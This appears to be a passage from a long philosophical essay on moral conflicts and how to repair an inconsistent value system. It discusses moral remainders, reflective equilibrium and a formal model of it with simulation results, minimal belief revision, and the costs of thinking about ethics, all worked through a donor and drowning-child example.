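Sometimes the conflict disappears when someone looks up the facts. Using data on the American and Canadian systems, the physicians Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein argued that the United States could provide health care for everyone without a larger health budget. Many Americans had assumed that their country could not both cover everyone and limit its health spending. If Woolhandler and Himmelstein were right, nobody had to decide which goal mattered more. The donor might likewise find an option that does well on both scales, perhaps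 a hospice charity that also works in famine areas. She might look for one for ten minutes before devoting an evening to the weights.

### What the overridden value leaves behind

Suppose your sister's labour begins on Saturday morning, and you drive her to hospital instead of taking your neighbour to the airport. Almost everyone would think you made the right choice, but you would probably still feel bad about the neighbour, ring him to apologise, and offer to pay for his taxi.

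In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams used reactions like these to argue that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If you believe both that a train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten, and the timetable lists ten, you stop believing that it leaves at nine. But if you want both to go to a concert and to see a friend, and you choose the friend, you may still wish you had heard the music. Williams thought that an overridden obligation similarly survives the decision, as regret or a duty to make amends. Philosophers call this a moral remainder.

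One of Williams's examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek legend who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon was right that he had to do this, it would be disturbing if he thought his duty to his daughter had therefore vanished. Fives (2024) explains how the philosophers Williams opposed use agglomeration (combining two duties into one) and "ought implies can" to derive an inconsistency from this case.

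Williams blocked this by rejecting agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that moral conflicts arise from circumstances, but thinks Williams gave up too much. Beirlaen's proposal lets us combine two duties if the person can carry out both. You could then conclude that you ought to keep both promises on a quiet Saturday, but not on the day of the birth, when you can't keep both.

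Does the remainder show that your values were inconsistent, or only that keeping one promise meant giving something up? One reason to think it shows more than a loss is that the neighbour is entitled to something. If you choose the seaside for your holiday and it rains, you may regret missing the mountains, but you don't owe anyone an apology. If the neighbour's claim on you had lapsed when your sister rang, it would be hard to explain why you should pay for the taxi.

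W. D. Ross thought that when a more important duty outweighs a promise, the promise still counts for something and leaves a duty to make it up to the other person. In an example from Joel Feinberg that supports this view, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think that he did nothing wrong but ought to pay the owner. So a person can owe amends for an act that was right, and we need not suppose that the hiker's duty to leave the cabin alone was still in full force.

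Regret is weaker evidence than a duty to make amends. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but he broke no duty. People can even feel guilty about violating a claim that was never valid. After Huck lied to protect Jim, he felt that he had wronged Miss Watson. His guilt looks like a remainder as Williams describes it, but she had no right to Jim, and Huck owed her nothing.

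These examples suggest that a remainder is usually evidence of a conflict in practice rather than a contradiction. You can drive your sister, apologise to your neighbour, and still believe that people should keep their promises. Apologising doesn't commit you to the further claims that would turn Saturday's conflict into a contradiction.

In the drowning child case, by contrast, a reader who decides that declining to help the distant child is wrong after all has given up a false belief, and she should owe nobody anything for giving it up. She may miss the money, but only as the holidaymaker misses the mountains. Someone who is unsure which kind of conflict she has could therefore ask whether anyone would still have a claim on her after she decided. If so, she should probably keep both principles and make amends. If not, one of the principles may be mistaken. The test depends on her judging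 correctly who has a claim, as Huck's case shows.

The donor can ask the same question about her gifts. If she chooses famine relief, the hospice loses a donation it would have liked, but its score of 10 for people nearby already reflects that loss. If she had told the hospice to expect her money, however, she would also owe it at least an explanation. She should include that obligation in the scores before midnight, while it can still affect her choice.

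## Repairing a value system piece by piece

After the donor names a charity and the midnight deadline passes, her principles still conflict, and she will face the same question when the offer comes again next year. She can't rebuild all her values at once, but she can adjust them a few at a time, using some of them to judge the others.

### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this process in the 1950s, when he asked how anyone could justify the rules of logic. He answered, roughly, that we change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we refuse to accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls later used the same method to defend his theory of justice and coined the term "reflective equilibrium", as Beisbart and Brun (2024) point out in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*. The term refers to the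 state a person reaches when she has adjusted her principles and judgements to each other until they fit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as holding that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", not only about particular cases. A judgement is a view that someone already holds, while a principle is a proposed summary of her views. If she has always thought that distance makes no moral difference, that belief is one of her judgements, even though it is general. Reflective equilibrium lets her revise beliefs of every kind, unlike approaches that treat some moral beliefs as fixed. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, she also considers background theories, such as economists' views on foreign aid.

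This description leaves a lot open, including how much simpler a principle has to be before she should give up a judgement for it.

### A formal version

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered this question with a model that a computer can run. The agent in the model has a set of commitments, which may be inconsistent, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. She scores the combination from 0 to 1 in three ways:

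- **Fit.** Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1 mismatch. Anything the theory implies that she has no view on counts as 0.3. She divides the total by the number of statements under discussion, squares the result and subtracts it from 1.
- **Simplicity.** She takes the number of principles minus one, divides it by the number of statements the theory implies, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. A theory with one principle therefore scores 1.
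- **Faithfulness.** Each of her starting commitments that she has dropped or denied counts as 1. She then uses the same formula as for fit.

In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues give fit a weight of 0.35, simplicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The agent chooses the theory with the highest total score for her current commitments, then the commitments with the highest total score for that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

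We can apply the model to the drowning-child set by adding two possible principles, P and Q. P requires people to prevent very bad things whenever the sacrifice is morally insignificant, however far away the victims are. It implies (a) and (c), and contradicts (b). Q requires people to rescue only those near them. It implies (a) and (b), and contradicts (c). Neither principle implies (d), and P and Q contradict each other. The agent starts with commitments (a) to (d) and no view on P or Q.

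| Step | Theory | Commitments | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | P, (d) | (a), (b), (c), (d) | 0.960 |
| 2. Adjust commitments | P, (d) | (a), (c), (d), P, not-(b), not-Q | 0.982 |
| 3. Choose a theory | P | (a), (c), (d), P, not-(b), not-Q | 0.988 |
| 4. Adjust commitments | P | (a), (c), P, not-(b), not-Q | 0.989 |

In step 1, the theory contradicts (b), which counts as 1, and implies two things she has no view on, P and not-Q, which count as 0.3 each. Fit is therefore 1 - (1.6/6)², or about 0.93. In step 2 she gives up (b), because the improvement in fit outweighs the loss of faithfulness. This completes one round of adjustment and removes the contradiction.

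The second round is stranger because she gives up (d) without being given a reason to doubt that the two cases differ only in distance. She drops (d) from her theory to make it simpler, then stops believing it because the theory no longer implies it. This looks like an artefact of the model. A modeller could avoid it by treating (d) as background information and holding it fixed, as Beisbart and colleagues suggest for background theories.

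The model also allows the opposite conclusion. In step 1, a theory made up of Q and (d) scores the same as one made up of P and (d), so the agent picks one at random. If she picks Q, she keeps (b), rejects (c) and decides that she need not help the distant child. Both end points have the highest score any combination can reach. The method shows that she can't keep all four statements, which she already knew, but it doesn't determine whether she should send the money.

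The outcome also depends on the weights. If we swap the weights of fit and faithfulness, the agent adopts P or Q but keeps all four of her original statements, because abandoning any of them now carries too large a penalty. She still has the original contradiction, and her new principle conflicts with one of the four statements.

### Whether the process ends in consistency

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024, *Introduction*), Freivogel and Cacean tested the model on 576,000 set-ups. They combined 4,000 pairs of argument structures and random starting commitments with 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model. Each set-up involved six to nine statements and their negations. Two versions used Beisbart and colleagues' squared formulas, and two left out the squaring. In one squared and one unsquared version, the agent could change her attitude to only one statement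 at each step.

Their chapter *Consistency* gives the share of end points at which the agent's commitments were consistent:

| Version | Inconsistent start | Consistent start |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, any change allowed (the original) | 45.7% | 95.9% |
| Squared, one change at a time | 44.8% | 95.5% |
| Not squared, any change allowed | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Not squared, one change at a time | 63.9% | 98.6% |

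In the original model, an agent who started with a contradiction still had one at more than half of the end points. Occasionally, an agent who started with consistent commitments ended with inconsistent ones. These rates depend heavily on which weights the researchers included. Of the 36 sets of weights, 16 favoured fit, 16 favoured faithfulness and four treated them equally. Without squaring, the process always removed a contradiction if fit had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if fit had less. With squaring, the change was more gradual as the weight on fit increased. Freivogel and Cacean decline to draw a general conclusion about which version performs best.

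With nine statements, each of which an agent can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3^9 = 19,683 possible sets of commitments. The agent in the second row changes at most one attitude, so she has only 19 sets to compare, yet she removed contradictions almost as often. This is encouraging for a limited agent, but unlike a real person, the simulated agent always knows exactly what every theory implies.

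*Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) concludes that anyone in reflective equilibrium must have consistent views. This is compatible with the simulations, which show where a process of adjustment stops. The paper defines equilibrium as a state that meets certain conditions, and an agent can stop adjusting before she reaches that state.

### Giving up as little as possible

A simpler rule is to restore consistency with the smallest possible change. In 1985 the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to do this when someone accepts a new belief. In their theory, she gives up only what she must, and if she has a choice, she gives up the least entrenched beliefs, meaning those she would be most willing to lose.

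Suppose a reader accepts (a), (b) and (c). These are consistent, because the pond and the famine might differ in some way besides distance. She then examines the other possible differences, decides that none is real, and accepts (d). Her four beliefs are now inconsistent, so she has to give up one of the first three.

- If she ranks them (a), (c), (b), from most to least entrenched, she gives up (b). She must help the distant child.
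- If she ranks them (a), (b), (c), she gives up (c). Distance matters after all, and she need not help.

Both readers have followed the rule correctly. The result again depends on the ranking, but the theory limits how beliefs can be ranked. No belief can be more entrenched than something it implies, because giving up the implication means giving up the belief too. For example, (c) implies that distance makes no difference to whether we may harm someone. The second reader can therefore give up (c) and keep this narrower claim, which she would lose unnecessarily if she simply crossed (c) out.

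The 1985 theory also requires her to accept the new belief, whatever it is. This makes sense for a corrected train timetable, but less so for (d), which she might decide she was wrong to accept. Later theories allow her to reject it.

The smallest change to a person's beliefs may require a large change in how she lives. If Singer is right, a reader who gives up (b) will have to rethink much of what she buys.

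### Why reasoning is not enough

Dietrich and colleagues prove that a person can't reason her way out of a contradiction, given a definition of reasoning they take from the philosopher John Broome. On this definition, she reasons when she brings some of her attitudes to mind, follows a rule, and thereby forms a new one. For example, she might say to herself, "Doctors recommend resting. So, I shall rest." Because this kind of reasoning only adds attitudes, it can't remove the ones that contradict each other.

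A reader's attitudes are inconsistent, in their sense, if no rational set contains them all. In that case, no rational set contains them all plus another attitude either. If she reasons from (a), (c) and (d) to the conclusion that she must give, she is still inconsistent and now also has a belief that openly contradicts (b).

Dietrich and colleagues show that, with suitable rules, a person can reason her way to every attitude that follows from those she has, without making consistent attitudes inconsistent. But she can't always use reasoning to fill every gap in her attitudes that rationality requires her to fill, unless she risks inconsistency.

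They accept that people lose inconsistent beliefs but attribute this to automatic processes. On their view, the reader sees the clash and finds she no longer believes (b). The philosopher Daniel Drucker objects that this definition is too narrow. If an argument convinces you that it isn't raining, you stop believing that it is, and it seems natural to say that your reasoning caused both changes. The disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning". On either view, deriving more conclusions reveals a conflict, but something else has to determine which belief is given up.

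### How people change their minds

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argued in 2012 that people often revise their moral views by comparing cases, without looking for a general principle. Someone notices that she has judged two similar cases differently and searches for a morally relevant difference. If she can't find one, she has a reason to change one of the judgements. Many readers of Singer's article probably compare the pond with the appeal letter in this way before they have any theory about distance. The method takes little effort, but it doesn't determine which judgement to change.

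Settling moral disputes by comparing cases depends on people not treating every difference as relevant. Someone who would help a nearby child but not a distant one could always say that the distant child is a different child. But if everyone could use that excuse, nobody could object to being treated differently from someone else, and comparing cases would no longer help people settle disputes.

Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel studied conflicts between a principle and a case in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). Many of their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle. In two experiments, participants then considered a dilemma in which the vast majority of people judged it wrong to do what would produce the most good. Afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted several hours.

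This is what the rule of minimal change predicts if their judgement about the case was more entrenched than the principle, but it does not show that their views improved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' acceptance of a principle can depend on the order in which they read some cases. The change may also fade within a month. Singer hoped readers would do the opposite, keeping his principle and revising their judgement about giving.

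In 2016, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argued that people adjust many beliefs together, including beliefs about facts, until those beliefs form a coherent whole. Holyoak and Dan Simon had earlier studied how people decided an invented libel case. As participants reached a verdict, they changed their views on separate questions, such as whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system, so that more of their answers supported the verdict.

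Someone who has decided not to give to the famine appeal might, in the same way, come to believe that relief funds waste their money. That belief would give her a reason to reject (d) and make her views consistent, but she would have formed it because of her decision. Before relying on such a belief, she should check whether she held it before she opened the letter, or look for evidence from someone who doesn't know what she decided.

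### Which conflicts deserve the effort

Repairing a principle can improve every later choice that depends on it, while thinking about one difficult choice helps only with that choice. So the value of computation, the expected improvement from thinking further, is higher for conflicts that recur. Suppose a woman considers three conflicts and subtracts 1 unit of value for each hour of thought. All the figures are her guesses for the next ten years.

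| Conflict | Choices affected | Gain per choice if she corrects a mistake | Chance that thinking corrects it | Expected gain | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pond and famine appeals | 100 | 20 | 5% | 100 | 20 |
| Promises and people in need | 10 | 30 | 10% | 30 | 5 |
| The mere addition paradox | 0 | - | 5% | 0 | 50 |

She should start with either of the first two conflicts. The third doesn't affect anything she will do, although it might matter to someone who advises a government on population policy. If the chance of correcting a mistake about famine appeals were 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected gain would be only 10 units and she should leave that conflict unresolved. She can't know such a probability with any precision, so the table is useful mainly for ruling out conflicts that hardly ever affect a choice.

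In *Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)* (2014), Kaj Sotala argues that people who enjoy ethical theory overestimate these gains. His first argument is that we have little access to the parts of our minds that produce moral judgements, so any theory we state in words will be a crude summary of them. Refining it further is like calculating to six digits with instruments that measure only three. He thinks people with a rough idea of what they want would do better to study which charities work.

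Sotala's comparison seems right for many disputes between versions of utilitarianism. It is less convincing for the drowning-child set, where the two possible answers are that a person may keep her money or must give much of it away. That is a disagreement about the first digit. Studying which charities work also won't help her decide whether she has to give to any of them.

His second argument is that the theories people find convincing are often not what moves them to act. Someone who started out wanting to prevent suffering may end up asking what utilitarianism requires, and then do the minimum needed to stop feeling guilty. Sotala came close to burnout and felt better after he began asking what he wanted to do instead of what he should do, though he admitted it was too early to know whether this would make him more productive. He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found Singer's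 arguments for vegetarianism convincing but changed his diet, at least for a time, only after watching a film of a slaughterhouse.

These are anecdotes, and one reader replied that thinking about ethics had changed his life and taught him a great deal. But they suggest that the downsides of thinking about ethics go beyond the time it takes. They also point to another way of repairing a conflict. Sotala quotes a discussion of the Chinese philosopher Mencius, who advised a king who had spared a frightened ox but neglected his own subjects. Besides pointing out the inconsistency, Mencius told the king to begin with his feelings for his own family and gradually extend them to other people's families. If the reader of the famine appeal accepts that she ought to give but feels nothing, she may need this kind of practice more than another argument.

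### Judging a theory by how it changes

Another proposal is to treat ethical theories as learning procedures, and to ask how well each one helps a person revise her views as she learns more. If people never finish repairing their values, it may be a mistake to judge a theory only by the verdicts it supports today. Someone who judges acts by their consequences can respond quickly to new evidence, but a bad estimate or a convenient excuse can also mislead her quickly. Someone who follows fixed rules is harder to mislead but slower to correct a bad rule. Someone who tries to develop good character changes gradually, though others may find it hard to check whether she is improving.

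Suppose a donor receives one report a year on whether a relief fund does good, and each report is right 70% of the time. If she always follows the latest report, she is right 70% of the time. If she follows the majority of the last five, she is right about 84% of the time, as long as the fund doesn't change. But if a good fund turns bad, the majority rule has only a 27% chance of being right in the first year, while the latest report still has a 70% chance. The better method depends on how often funds change.

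The proposal suits a limited agent, who will be revising her values all her life, but she still needs some idea of what counts as a better moral view. Without one, she can't tell whether her theory is helping her learn or only helping her change her mind. Similarly, the donor can tell which procedure works better only because there is a fact about whether the fund does good.

### Systematising without moral facts

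Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts for a theory to describe. For them, repairing a value system seems to need a different justification. A scientist fits a curve to her data because she hopes to discover something that exists independently of the curve. If nothing like that exists in ethics, a person could skip the repairs and do whatever feels right in each case.

She might answer that she happens to like consistency. That is a weak reason, because she presumably also cares about many other things, such as her friends, her comfort and the children in the famine, and there is no obvious reason why consistency should matter more to her than these.

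She might answer instead that inconsistent preferences will cost her money, but few people ever face a money pump. Each of the donor's cyclic preferences also reflects something she cares about. To break the cycle, she has to give up one of them, and she may mind that more than losing £3.

Strict consistency, however, doesn't depend on what she likes. "I will give everyone equal help" and "I will give my friends extra help" can't both describe what she does. Even if she declines to think about the conflict, she will sooner or later treat her friends and strangers in some particular way. Similarly, the reader of the famine appeal will either send the money or keep it, even if there is no moral fact about which is right. If she cares about the distant child at all, she has a reason to look at what she is choosing before she throws the letter away.

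This gives her a reason to notice where her plans conflict, but not the reason philosophers often want for adopting a single principle that covers every case. She could consistently have many values and decide between them case by case, as long as she doesn't also claim to follow a rule that her choices break.

### The charge of tidying up prejudice

Anyone who starts from her own judgements may end up with a neater version of her prejudices. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* records the complaint that the method is "reprehensibly conservative", and Beisbart and colleagues cite Richard Brandt among those who made it. They reply that how conservative the method is depends on how much weight someone gives faithfulness.

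The reply is correct but incomplete. Giving faithfulness less weight makes it easier for a person to leave her starting point, but it doesn't ensure that she moves in a good direction. If most of her judgements are prejudiced in the same way, the simplest theory that fits them will probably be prejudiced too, as Huckleberry Finn's would have been.

People also can't assume that their errors will cancel out if everyone follows the method of reflective equilibrium. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium. The communities found it surprisingly hard to settle on a small number of equilibria. If people can reach conflicting equilibria, reaching one is not enough to show that a person's views are right.

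Defenders of the method have two better replies. The first is that Rawls excluded from the starting point any judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This would remove some self-serving beliefs, perhaps including (b) for a reader who wants to keep her money, but not a prejudice that she holds calmly and gains nothing from.

The other reply is that wide reflective equilibrium brings in information from outside her moral views. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, gives the example of a computer program that matches kidney donors with patients. Suppose it gives priority to patients in better general health, which seems reasonable. Data on its decisions might show that it disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. The designers could have checked their principles for contradictions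 without discovering this. Once they know, they can use their belief in fairness to revise the rule.

The correction still depends on their having that belief. A designer who didn't care about poorer patients could read the same data and change nothing. So a person repairing her values should be slow to discard a judgement just because it fits badly with the rest.
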